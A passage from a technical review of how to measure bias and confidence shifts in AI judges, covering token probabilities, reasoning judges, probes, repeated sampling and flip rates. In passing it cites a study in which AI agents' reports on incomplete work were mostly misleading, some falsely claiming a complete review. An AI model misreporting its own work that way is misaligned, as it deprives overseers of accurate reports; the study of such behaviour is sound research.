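Large shifts in both directions would suggest that a judge is sensitive to wording in general rather than biased by a particular cue. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), a study of decision models that also take images, found that hidden shifts were mostly in the direction of the cue. When the decision did not change, an incorrect judgment in the prompt raised the probability of the wrong answer it named by 0.07 on average, and a correct one raised the probability of the right answer by 0.05. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev on classic psychological biases. According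 to a summary in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), prompts meant to induce bias changed Jev's probabilities but not its answers, though the order of the options and irrelevant numbers did change its answers.

Swapping the order of the answers shows the opposite problem, where the mean shift hides changed verdicts. Perplexity Decider changed 8% of its verdicts, but it had no overall preference for either position, so the changes cancelled out and its mean shift was only −0.01.

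### When the average is hidden too

A bias can leave the verdict unchanged on many items and still show up in the overall verdict shift. In the median model, the claimed majority raised the share of verdicts for the favoured answer by 15 percentage points and the mean probability of that answer by 10 points. In all eight models, the shift in verdicts was at least as large as the shift in mean probability. For Clef, the shifts were 27 and 26 points.

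This is probably because the same push moves a probability near one half much further than one near 0 or 1, so the items that move furthest are also the ones closest to the threshold. In the previous section's example, a cue lowers every probability by the same amount, which makes verdicts look less informative than they were here.

The pairs in that test came from preference datasets, and the models often disagreed with the labels, choosing the "better" answer only 65 to 78% of the time. On the mathematics and science questions, they were right 92 to 100% of the time, and their verdicts were less informative. Padding the better answer lowered its probability in Jev by 0.16, but its share of the verdicts fell by only 9 points. In Perplexity Decider, the drops were 0.06 and 1 point. Tev1 showed a similar gap, while in the other five models the two measures agreed to within about a point. The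 risk of missing an average shift in probability is therefore greater on easy items, where few verdicts are close to a tie.

Even probabilities can hide a reaction when they are already close to 0 or 1. An angry tone lowered the better answer's probability by 0.47 for the median model, but the worse answer's by only 0.05. On these questions, the median model had given the worse answer a probability below 0.10 before the angry tone was added, so it could not fall much further. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the models tolerate anger in bad answers.

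### Confident verdicts and calibration

Most cues flipped close calls. Excluding tests that used an emotional tone or put a citation on the better answer, verdicts with a probability below 0.7 made up about a quarter of all verdicts but three in five of the flips. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which Lukassen and colleagues cite, reports a similar result for Jev. Reversing the order of two answers changed 46% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 at 0.9 or above.

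The two exceptions flipped even confident verdicts. Among verdicts that a model had given with a probability above 0.9, a tone on the better answer flipped about half, and a citation on the better answer flipped 14%. A test that records only verdicts would therefore detect the effects of both cues even in a set with few near ties.

Those reactions may not count as bias, however. The citations were invented, and some were absurd, such as one that credits Nelson Mandela with a remark about the last step in a bird's development. The angry version of an arithmetic answer begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a judge asked about helpfulness could reasonably mark that down. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions, and the only checks on whether they were as clear as the originals are those reported with CALM. The largest shifts in the table are therefore the weakest evidence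 of bias. Shifts caused by the order of the answers are clearer evidence, because the prompt told the models to ignore the order.

Better-calibrated models were not consistently less biased. On the preference pairs, Perplexity Decider's calibration error was 0.07, close to the lowest, but claimed majorities changed 26% of its verdicts. Tev1's error was slightly higher, at 0.09, but claimed majorities changed only 4% of its verdicts. Across the eight models, the rank correlations between calibration and average bias ranged from −0.36 to 0.40, depending on the measure and the dataset. With so few models, a correlation would need to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could still exist.

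### Two programming problems

The most striking figures come from a much smaller experiment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested language models as judges of computer code. For one judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, they also read the probability of the first token that committed it to an answer. They drew one easy and one hard problem at random, showed the correct solution first or second, and ran each arrangement with and without a phrase such as "Communicates in a confident, constructive tone." The phrase always described the first solution.

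| Problem | Correct solution | Its probability without the phrase | With the phrase | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | First | 1.0 | 1.0 | Stays correct |
| Easy | Second | 0.977 | 0.594 | Stays correct |
| Hard | First | 0.012 | 0.707 | Becomes correct |
| Hard | Second | 0.44 | 0.15 | Stays wrong |

For the last row, the paper gives the probability of the wrong solution, which rose from 0.562 to 0.852. The table shows one minus each of these values, 0.438 and 0.148.

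In the second row, the judge went from near certainty to almost a tie without changing its verdict. But the table comes from only eight measurements of one model on two problems. The prompt also asked the judge to solve the problem before comparing the solutions, so each probability depends on what it happened to write first. This judge was also very unstable. When Zhao and colleagues repeated code-generation prompts without any cue, it gave the same verdict only 59% of the time, barely better than chance. A second run without the phrase might have given quite different figures.

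The direction of the effect is much more certain, and this judge's bias is visible from its verdicts alone. Across the full set of code-generation problems, a longer note that also called the second solution's tone hesitant raised the judge's accuracy from 61% to 93% when the correct solution came first, and lowered it from 44% to 8% when the correct solution came second.

### Do the findings apply to judges that write explanations?

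The seven ordinary judges in the October study returned only text, so their hidden shifts are unknown. They were, however, more likely to flip on prompts where typed decision models also flipped. A language-model judge of 2026 flipped on 27% of the prompts where a typed decision model flipped, and on 10% of those where the typed model kept its verdict. Between two typed decision models, the rates were similar, at 26% and 10%.

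Lukassen and colleagues also estimated how prone each prompt is to flip verdicts, separately for the two kinds of judge and after allowing for the individual judge and the test. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.95, meaning that the prompts most likely to flip one kind of judge were also the most likely to flip the other. Two judges could still easily differ on any single prompt, because the prompt accounted for about 40% of the remaining variation in flips.

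Other evidence of similarity comes from shared mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked at the criteria on which Jev was most confidently wrong. On those criteria, language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time.

The size of a bias carries over less well from one model to another. Swapping the answers biased all eight typed decision models and claimed majorities biased five, but neither biased any of the five language-model judges of 2026. Retraining a model can also change its bias a lot. After allowing for random changes, claimed majorities changed 6 in 100 verdicts by Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 26 in 100 by Perplexity Decider and 27 in 100 by Clef, which are both built on it.

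One possible reason is that an explanation gives a judge the chance to reject the cue. On the Paris question, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claimed majority and wrote, "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy." But the two kinds of judge also differ in retraining, request format and how software reads the verdict, so the study can't separate these causes.

Hidden shifts could also be larger in ordinary models. *MM-SystemOneBias* compared decision models with their backbones, the general models they are built on. When the decision stayed the same, the average change in probability was 0.03 to 0.09 in the decision models, depending on the cue, and 0.06 to 0.16 in the backbones. The October study measured its 19 to 24% on typed decision models, so the figure could be higher or lower for a judge that explains its verdicts.

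When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the verdict token's probability may not show whether a cue biased the judge without changing the verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), one such judge gave the verdict token a probability of at least 0.99998 in all 279 readable responses. A cue could still change how often the reasoning leads to each verdict, but detecting that would require repeated runs.

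## What token probabilities would and would not reveal

According to *Jagged Judges* (2026), many providers stopped returning token probabilities partly because outsiders could use them to copy a model. If providers returned these probabilities again, researchers could see confidence shifts in any judge that answers immediately, but they would still miss most shifts in judges that reason before answering.

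### Certain at the end, but not repeatable

Suppose a judge labels the earlier reply about household chemicals, the one without the precautions. Its reasoning can go two ways.

| Reasoning | Chance of this reasoning | Probability of SAFE after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The omission is minor | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.594 |
| The omission is dangerous | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

Whichever way the reasoning goes, the judge ends up 99% sure. Yet if someone sends the prompt many times, about 60% of the verdicts will be SAFE and 40% UNSAFE. The verdict probability of SAFE is the sum of the last column, 0.598. In general, for a prompt $x$, a verdict $v$ and every reasoning text $z$ that the judge might write,

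$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, z)$$

When a judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict, an interface that returns token probabilities gives only $P(v \mid x, z)$, the probability of verdict $v$ on input $x$ given the one text $z$ that the judge happened to write. It does not give the verdict's overall probability, $P(v \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, z)$, which sums over every text the judge could have written. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses the same sum for reasoning models in general and notes that it also differs from the probability the model gives when it answers without reasoning.

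If a cue raises the chance of the lenient reasoning from 0.60 to 0.80, the verdict probability of SAFE rises to 0.794, a confidence shift of almost 0.20, but the token probabilities after each kind of reasoning stay the same. A researcher who ran each version once would see either no change or a reversal, and could not determine the size of the shift from either result.

Averaging the token probability of SAFE over many runs and counting the verdicts both give the right answer. In this example, the variance is 0.240 for a single verdict and 0.230 for a single token probability, so averaging the probabilities needs only about 4% fewer runs. The reduction is larger when the token probability after the reasoning is further from 0 or 1. If the judge answers without reasoning first, a single token probability can replace all the runs, apart from the noise floor.

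Even with access to the weights, the sum can't be computed, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) had full access to sixteen open models and still estimated answer probabilities by sampling. They stopped the reasoning at several points, let the model continue many times from each, and counted the final answers. In one of their examples, the answer 12 is the most probable at first, but probability shifts from 12 to 18 as the reasoning proceeds. The same method could show at which point in a judge's reasoning a cue takes effect.

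### The verdict token as a copy

Several experiments confirm that reasoning pushes the final token probability towards 0 or 1. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured how widely a judge's probability was spread over the possible verdicts, which were scored from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o compared pairs from RewardBench, a set of answers with human preference labels, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. The spread fell proportionally less in the small model Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.318 to 0.215.

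A model can also assign near-certainty to a wrong answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) asked vision-language models to reason and answer, then repeat both steps with the earlier text still in the conversation. After one round, the answer's probability was close to 1. In a separate test, the model's answer tended to have a higher probability when the reasoning mentioned it more often, even when the answer was wrong.

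A probability near 1 can mean that the judge would reach the same verdict every time, or that it has settled on one of several verdicts it could have reached. Both happen. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged how 774 runs by AI agents reported incomplete work, judging each run eight times. The eight verdicts agreed for 705 runs and differed for the other 69. Most of the disagreement was over the distinction that the study's main result depends on.

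*Cherry-pick Override* reports a failed attempt to detect a judge's hesitation from its token probabilities. Haoran Xu had judges check claims against evidence and answer SUPPORTS, REFUTES, NOT_ENOUGH_INFO or CONFLICTING. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset labeled the claim "conflicting", but a panel of three judges returned REFUTES with a mean confidence of 0.96. That figure averages the confidence the judges wrote in their replies, so it doesn't show whether CONFLICTING was a close second when they chose the verdict.

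Xu looked for such close seconds in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model. Xu first asked for a single letter. The runners-up were mostly punctuation and fragments of words, and the other three verdict letters each had a probability below one in ten billion. Xu then used the study's normal prompt, which requires a short explanation before the verdict, and got the near-certain verdict tokens described in the previous section. In the 57 responses where the judge took a side on a claim labelled as conflicting, CONFLICTING was never among the twenty most probable tokens. Xu concludes that the verdict token merely copied a decision the judge had already written in prose.

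A judge may still be able to identify evidence for the other side despite the missing probability. In another test, Xu asked judges to list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. gpt-oss-120b still took a side on 58 claims labelled conflicting, and for 27 of them its own list included evidence for the opposite side. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, since the labels are open to dispute. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one marked three as conflicting and the other marked two, with no overlap.

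The near-certain token probabilities also didn't show that a verdict could change between providers. The provider that Xu used for the main study did not return logprobs, so the second attempt used a different one, with the same model and prompts at temperature zero. The two providers' verdicts differed on 62 of 279 claims, although the second provider's verdict tokens were all nearly certain. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the differences, because 28 verdicts moved from taking a side to CONFLICTING and only five moved the other way. The providers may have run the model differently.

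### Reading the first token instead

Another way to avoid this problem is to read the probabilities before the judge writes anything. Some evaluation software compares the scores of the two verdict letters as candidates for the first token of the reply and picks the letter with the higher score, even if the judge would have begun with some other word. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested how this affects measurements of position bias.

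They ran five small open judges, three of them from the Qwen3 family, on 620 pairs of answers from JudgeBench and 419 from LLMBar. JudgeBench has many technical questions, and LLMBar tests how well answers follow instructions. They told the judges to answer with exactly one character and switched off Qwen3's separate reasoning mode. They showed each pair in both orders and obtained the verdict in two ways, by reading the first token and by letting the judge write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if it had not yet reached a verdict.

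Despite the instruction, the Qwen3 judges often started to explain instead. Depending on the model and the letters used for the answers, this happened in at least one of the two orders on 12 to 49% of the JudgeBench pairs. In the 924 such cases that the team could analyse, swapping the answers changed which one the judge preferred in 89.7% of the first-token verdicts but only 47.5% of the written ones. Such a change means that the judge chose the same position both times, and in 827 of the 829 first-token changes it was the first position. The first-token probabilities in these cases reflected the layout of the prompt and almost nothing about the answers.

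Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten combinations of judge, benchmark and answer letters. The judges were close to guessing on these pairs, and a judge that always chose the first answer would also be right half the time if each pair appeared in both orders. A developer who checked only accuracy would therefore see little wrong with the first-token method, even though it overstates position bias.

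The 89.7% is based on 924 cases, all from Qwen3 models answering the same 620 questions and about three quarters from Qwen3-8B alone. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini nearly always began with a verdict, so the two methods hardly differed for them. But Villuri and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-mini changed its opening verdict during its explanation in 5.4% of the cases they checked, while Llama-3.1-8B never did.

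One recommendation is to report how often a judge begins with a verdict, which takes one short query per prompt and no labelled data. This rate depends on the answer labels and the benchmark, so a figure from one study doesn't apply to others. For Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench, replacing the labels X and Y with 1 and 2 raised the rate from 51% to 68%. On LLMBar, the same model began with a verdict every time.

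### Looking inside the model

Researchers who have a judge's weights can also read its activations, the numbers it computes from the prompt before scoring the next token. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something of interest from those numbers.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained probes on the activations of 50 open judges to predict which of two answers people preferred. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is the worse one, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, while the probes reached 84.6%. Much of that lead comes from length, since always choosing the shorter answer gives 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Some information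 about quality was therefore present in the activations but missing from the verdicts, though this doesn't show that the judges used it.

The judges' probabilities did not reveal these errors. Keeping only the verdicts with the largest probability gap between the two options gave an average accuracy of 43.1% across all possible cutoffs, lower than the accuracy of all the verdicts together. On the other seven benchmarks, more confident verdicts were more accurate, so probabilities are a useful guide to errors except where a bias makes the judge confidently wrong.

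Probes need labelled examples, and a probe trained on one benchmark can fail on another. Mukherjee and Sitaram found large gains only on benchmarks where length predicted the human label, and almost none on JudgeBench or on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time. *Auditing the Judge* found a more general benefit on mathematics problems. When reviewers could check 5% of the answers, ranking the answers by a probe caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than ranking by the probability of the verdict token. Those probes also did worse on a dataset they were not trained on.

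For reasoning judges, a probe can replace some repeated runs if the goal is to estimate correctness. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) applied a probe to the activations at the last token of a single run. On questions with a right answer, the probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had a calibration error of 0.025, compared with 0.202 for the winning verdict's share of ten votes. On RewardBench, which is easier, the probe's confidence estimates were too low, and its error was 0.067, compared with 0.041 for the vote share.

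The probes in these three studies predict whether a verdict is right, not how often the judge would repeat it. Training a probe to predict repeatability would require data from repeated runs. Activations are more useful for finding where a bias arises. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of the text to another. When Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off the few heads most responsible for position bias, the bias fell by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads.

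### When sampling is unavoidable

A cue can act on a reasoning judge in two ways. It can change which reasoning the judge writes, or it can change the verdict that follows from the same reasoning. If $P'$ stands for probabilities with the cue, the confidence shift is exactly

$$\sum_z \bigl[P'(z)-P(z)\bigr]P(v\mid z) \;+\; \sum_z P'(z)\bigl[P'(v\mid z)-P(v\mid z)\bigr]$$

The prompt is left out of the notation. In the household-chemicals example, the first sum is 0.196 and the second is zero.

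Token probabilities are the right way to measure the second sum. A researcher with the weights can take reasoning that the judge wrote with the cue, place it after the original prompt, which lacks the cue, and read the verdict's probability again. Any difference is the cue's direct effect on that verdict. The first sum requires a sample of reasoning texts from both versions of the prompt, and it is probably the larger of the two whenever the verdict token only repeats the conclusion already reached in the reasoning.

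| Question, given full access to the model | Judge that answers at once | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the judge to give this verdict? | One token probability | Repeated runs |
| How far does a cue shift the verdict probability? | One token probability with the cue and one without | Repeated runs with and without the cue |
| Does the cue change the verdict that follows from the same reasoning? | Does not apply | Token probabilities with the reasoning held fixed |
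| Is the verdict correct? | Outside labels | Outside labels |
| Which parts of the model carry the bias? | Changes to the activations | Changes to the activations |

When a judge answers without reasoning first, a researcher who sees only its text lacks the verdict probabilities that a bias study needs. Token probabilities would help much less with a reasoning judge, because the researcher would still have to send the prompt repeatedly.

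## Sending the same prompt many times

The most direct way to estimate a verdict probability is to send the judge the same prompt many times and count the verdicts. If a safety judge answers SAFE in 80 runs out of 100, the estimate for SAFE is 0.80. The method needs only the judge's text output, so it works on every interface and with judges that reason before giving a verdict.

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had language models score generated text and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its token probability. A summary with a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 would get 4.4. GPT-4's interface did not return token probabilities at the time, so *G-EVAL* sampled its scores repeatedly and used their frequencies instead. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists sampling as one of five families of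 methods that need only a model's text. The others use the model's stated confidence, its explanations, several agents, or a mixture of these.

### How precise a count is

Suppose $k$ of $K$ independent calls return SAFE. The estimate $f$ and its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true probability $p$, are

$$f = \frac{k}{K}, \qquad \text{SE}(f) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

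For $p = 0.8$, the standard error is 0.13 with ten calls and 0.04 with a hundred. Halving it takes four times as many calls.

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down when all the verdicts agree. The estimated error is then zero, as if ten calls had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{f + \frac{z^2}{2K} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{K} + \frac{z^2}{4K^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{K}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

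| SAFE verdicts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.82 |

After eight SAFE verdicts in ten, the item could still be a near tie.

A judge that gives the same verdict ten times may still give the other one fairly often. If the other verdict has probability $q$ on each call, the probability that it never appears in ten calls is $(1-q)^{10}$, which is still 5% when $q$ is 0.26. The 95% upper confidence limit on $q$ is therefore 26%. The limit is 45% after five identical verdicts and falls to 5% only after 59.

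Unanimity across a whole test is more informative. If the minority verdict had a probability of 0.20 on every item, only 11% of items would produce ten identical verdicts. In Temkit's test at temperature 1, almost nine in ten did, so the minority verdict must be much less likely than that on most items. The researcher still can't tell which unanimous items are closer to a tie.

### Detecting a shift on one item

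To see whether a cue changed the judge's confidence on a single item, one counts the verdicts with and without the cue and compares the two frequencies. Let $p$ be the verdict probability without the cue and $\hat p$ the probability with it. A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the number of calls in each condition is about

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p(1-p) + \hat p(1-\hat p)}{(\hat p - p)^2}$$

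For a fall from 0.90 to 0.80, this is 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 196 calls with the cue and 196 without.

| Without the cue | With the cue | Calls per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | about 20 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 196 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 389 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 683 |

Moderate shifts take far more calls to detect than drastic ones. Checking each of 500 items for a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would take 196,000 calls.

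### More items or more repeats

Most studies of bias need only the average shift over the whole test, so a single call per item and condition can be enough.

Suppose the judge sees each of $N$ items $K$ times without the cue and $K$ times with it. On item $i$, the difference between the two frequencies equals the true confidence shift, $\hat p_i - p_i$, plus a random error with variance

$$\frac{p_i(1-p_i) + \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{K}$$

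Let $w$ be the average of that numerator over all items, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true shift from item to item. If the items are a random sample of the material that interests the researcher, the variance of the estimated average shift is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{w}{K}\right)$$

More repeats reduce only the part with $w$, whereas more items reduce both parts. A budget of $B$ calls, half of them with the cue, allows $N = B/2K$ items, and the variance becomes

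$$\text{Var} = \frac{2}{B}\left(K\tau^2 + w\right)$$

This grows with $K$ whenever the cue affects some items more than others, so it is best to make one call per item and condition. The next table shows an invented case with 1,000 calls per condition, $w = 0.20$ and $\tau = 0.20$.

| Items | Calls per item and condition | Standard error of the average shift | Standard error of the shift on one item |
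|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.024 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.091 | 0.03 |

Judging a thousand items once in each condition gives a precise average shift, but the results for individual items are almost worthless because each can only be −1, 0 or 1. Repeated calls on five items measure the shift on each one well but show little about the cue's effect in general. In the same invented case, detecting an average shift of 0.05 takes about 750 calls per condition with one call per item and about 1,900 with ten calls per item.

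Using more items instead of more repeats helps less when the cue has nearly the same effect on every item. For the five invented items whose probabilities fell by 0.05 to 0.18, $\tau^2$ is so small that running ten repeats on each of a tenth as many items would raise the variance by only 5%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of ordinary test scores in the same way. In one example, a model's chance of answering correctly is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 across the questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling six cuts it by five ninths. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are sampled. Doubling the number of questions requires the same number of answers as sampling each question twice, but it cuts the variance in half.

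Miller also warns against treating repeated answers as independent data, such as by counting a hundred items judged ten times each as a thousand observations. The right procedure is to average the answers within each item and compute the standard error from those averages. Related items, such as several questions about one passage, need a similar correction. On one reading test, leaving out that correction made the standard error three times too small.

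Items can be expensive because someone may have to write them or check their labels. If preparing an item costs as much as $c$ calls, the best number of repeats per condition is $\sqrt{cw/(2\tau^2)}$. In the invented case, this gives five repeats when $c = 10$.

Repeats are also necessary for ranking items by how sure the judge is. A single verdict only divides items into two groups, and *Auditing the Judge* left single verdicts out of its main comparisons because they produce many ties. Ten verdicts per item give eleven possible frequencies. A sensible compromise is to judge every item a few times and use the remaining calls on the items that seem to have shifted most. The final estimate for those items should use only the new calls, since some items will have been selected because of a chance fluctuation.

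### How often verdicts flip in practice

Studies of repeated verdicts define the flip rate either as the share of runs that give the minority verdict or as the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If a judge picks answer A in eight runs and B in two, the first definition gives 20% and the second gives 36%, because 16 of the 45 pairs disagree. The pairwise rate estimates how often rerunning the prompt would change the verdict, which for two options is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the judge picks A.

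*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) uses disagreeing pairs. Four judges, all on Google's cloud platform and at temperature zero, compared ten models' answers with those of a fixed reference model. Ayyagari ran the judges ten times on the same answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2, two benchmarks that rank chatbots.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
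|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Run not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The flips came from a small share of the comparisons. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of its 5,000 comparisons. In the other 12.5%, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed, and half of these comparisons split seven to three or more evenly. The judges differed mainly in how many comparisons ever flipped. Among the comparisons that did flip, 34 to 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed for each judge.

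For Gemini, the main judge in the study, the flips hardly affected the ranking of the ten models. The same model came first in every run, and the models in the top three and top five never changed. Further down, two Llama models swapped places in four of the ten AlpacaEval runs. The Claude judges were less steady on Arena-Hard. Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least half of the pairs of runs. Even Haiku's top five differed in at least 36% of the pairs, because two models were almost tied for fifth place and one or two flips could reverse their order.

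A ranking can be repeatable and still depend on the choice of prompts. Ayyagari tested this with a bootstrap over the prompts, using one randomly chosen run per prompt in each draw. Two models next to each other in the ranking counted as indistinguishable if the higher one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the draws. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard and four of nine on AlpacaEval were indistinguishable. Averaging out the judge's noise changed neither count. Across all seven combinations of judge and benchmark, judge noise added one indistinguishable pair.

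Repeats would have helped so little because the judge's noise is a small part of the variance. A flip rate of 4.94% means that $p(1-p)$ averages about 0.025. For a model that wins 80% of its comparisons (ignoring ties), the variance of a single verdict is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the judge's noise accounts for about 15% of it. With 500 prompts, the win rate has a standard error of 1.8 points. Repeating each prompt endlessly would reduce that to 1.6 points, while adding another 500 prompts would reduce it to 1.3.

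*The Coin Flip Judge?* found much more noise, measured as the share of verdicts that went against the majority on each question. Abel Yagubyan gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 29 questions, each with two answers of similar quality, and asked for 50 verdicts per question at temperature 1. The share averaged 13.6%, and the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge the share exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions.

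A verdict has a 13.6% chance of differing from the majority. The paper takes this to mean that roughly one in seven verdicts would change on a second run, but two runs would disagree more often than that, somewhere between 14 and 24% of the time.

Yagubyan also asked how many calls it takes to find the majority verdict. A single verdict matched the majority of the 50 trials 86.6% of the time. On average, it took three verdicts to reach 90% agreement with that majority and 11 to reach 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts, and 50 were not enough to reach 95%. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the smaller samples came from the same 50 verdicts that defined the majority.

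A majority vote over eleven calls may be enough to settle a verdict, but it does not measure confidence, because it applies another threshold. If a cue lowers the probability of SAFE from 0.95 to 0.60, the majority will still be SAFE 75% of the time. The counts would show the shift, typically falling from about ten SAFE verdicts to about seven. Studies that use majority votes should therefore publish the counts as well.

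### Noise or answer order

Some of the 13.6% may not be noise. The paper is inconsistent about the order of the answers. According to the protocol, the order was random in each trial, and the measure of position bias defines "A" as the answer shown first. But in the limitations section, A is GPT-4o-mini's answer and B is GPT-4o's.

If A means GPT-4o-mini's answer and the order was random, the flips combine noise with position bias. A judge that always chose the first answer would pick each model's answer about half of the time and appear to be guessing. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the judge prefers a given answer when it comes first, $p_2$ the probability when it comes second, and $\bar p$ their average. Over random orders, the variance of a verdict is

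$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \tfrac12\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr] + \tfrac14(p_1-p_2)^2$$

The part in brackets is noise and the rest is position bias. With $p_1 = 0.95$ and $p_2 = 0.35$, the judge appears to prefer the answer with probability 0.65, and position accounts for 40% of the variance.

As a judge, GPT-4o-mini mostly chose A on 21 of the 29 questions. If its own answer always came first, the flips are pure noise, but the paper's finding of position bias becomes doubtful, because GPT-4o-mini may have favoured its own answers rather than the first position.

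At temperature zero, only 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts went against the majority. If A was always the same model's answer and the order was random, the order can't have mattered much to this judge, because shuffling the answers would otherwise have produced many more flips. GPT-4.1-mini split evenly on one question, which could mean that it followed position or that the answers were nearly tied. The saved prompts would show how the answers were ordered.

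A cleaner design repeats the prompt with the answers in each order and reports the counts for each order separately. Ayyagari always showed the reference answer first, so position bias cannot have caused the flips in that study, although it could have affected the win rates.

### A judge that rarely flips

Repetition can also show that one verdict per item was enough. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Claude Opus 4.8 judged eight times whether each of 774 agent reports admitted a gap in the agent's review, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a complete review. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

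In 43 of the 69 reports with mixed verdicts, the disagreement was mainly over whether the report had an unmentioned gap or a false claim. The study counts both as misleading, so these disagreements did not affect its main result. Based on the original single verdicts, 80.4% of reports were misleading. When the team repeatedly drew one of the eight verdicts for each report, the average was 81.1%, with a 95% range of 80.5 to 81.7%. The uncertainty from having only 774 reports is several times larger, at least 2.8 points in either direction.

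Gemini in Ayyagari's study was nearly as steady on the same measure. If each unstable comparison split between two verdicts, Gemini's flip rate on Arena-Hard implies that a single verdict matched the majority 95 to 98% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* is the outlier, at about 86%. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers and sampled small models at temperature 1. Opus 4.8 had an easier task, because its prompt included a computed list of the files the agent had never opened. A flip rate therefore applies to a particular judge, task and settings, and researchers have to measure it again for each new study.

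### When repeated verdicts mislead

You can estimate a verdict's probability by counting only if each call is a fresh random draw. Calls at temperature zero are not, so ten identical verdicts are not evidence that the other verdict has a probability below 26%. Ayyagari's flip rates were measured at temperature zero, so they give a noise floor for that setting rather than a measure of how sure the judges were.

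Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly varies from one third to one, spread evenly across the questions. Its true average is 67%, but at temperature zero it gets 75% of the questions right. Repeating the prompts at temperature zero would give the same inflated figure.

If the provider fixes the temperature or top-p, the verdict frequencies describe the judge at those settings. They are the right measure if people will use the judge the same way, but they may not apply to the same model elsewhere. A provider can also change its software during a long test, so alternating between calls with and without the cue is safer than finishing one condition before starting the other.

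Caching is harder to notice. If a provider stores a reply and returns it whenever the same prompt arrives, a hundred calls amount to one observation. Ayyagari did not switch caching off. Haiku's few flips show that the platform did not store every reply, but it may have stored some, in which case the true flip rates are higher than the reported ones. Caching could also explain part of the fortyfold gap between Haiku and Sonnet 4.5. Adding a random string to each prompt prevents the provider from reusing a stored reply, but it also changes the prompt slightly, so some of the variation may come from the string.

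Partial dependence between calls does damage too. If any two verdicts on the same item have a correlation of $\rho$ beyond what their shared probability explains, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE}(f) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}\,\bigl[1 + (K-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

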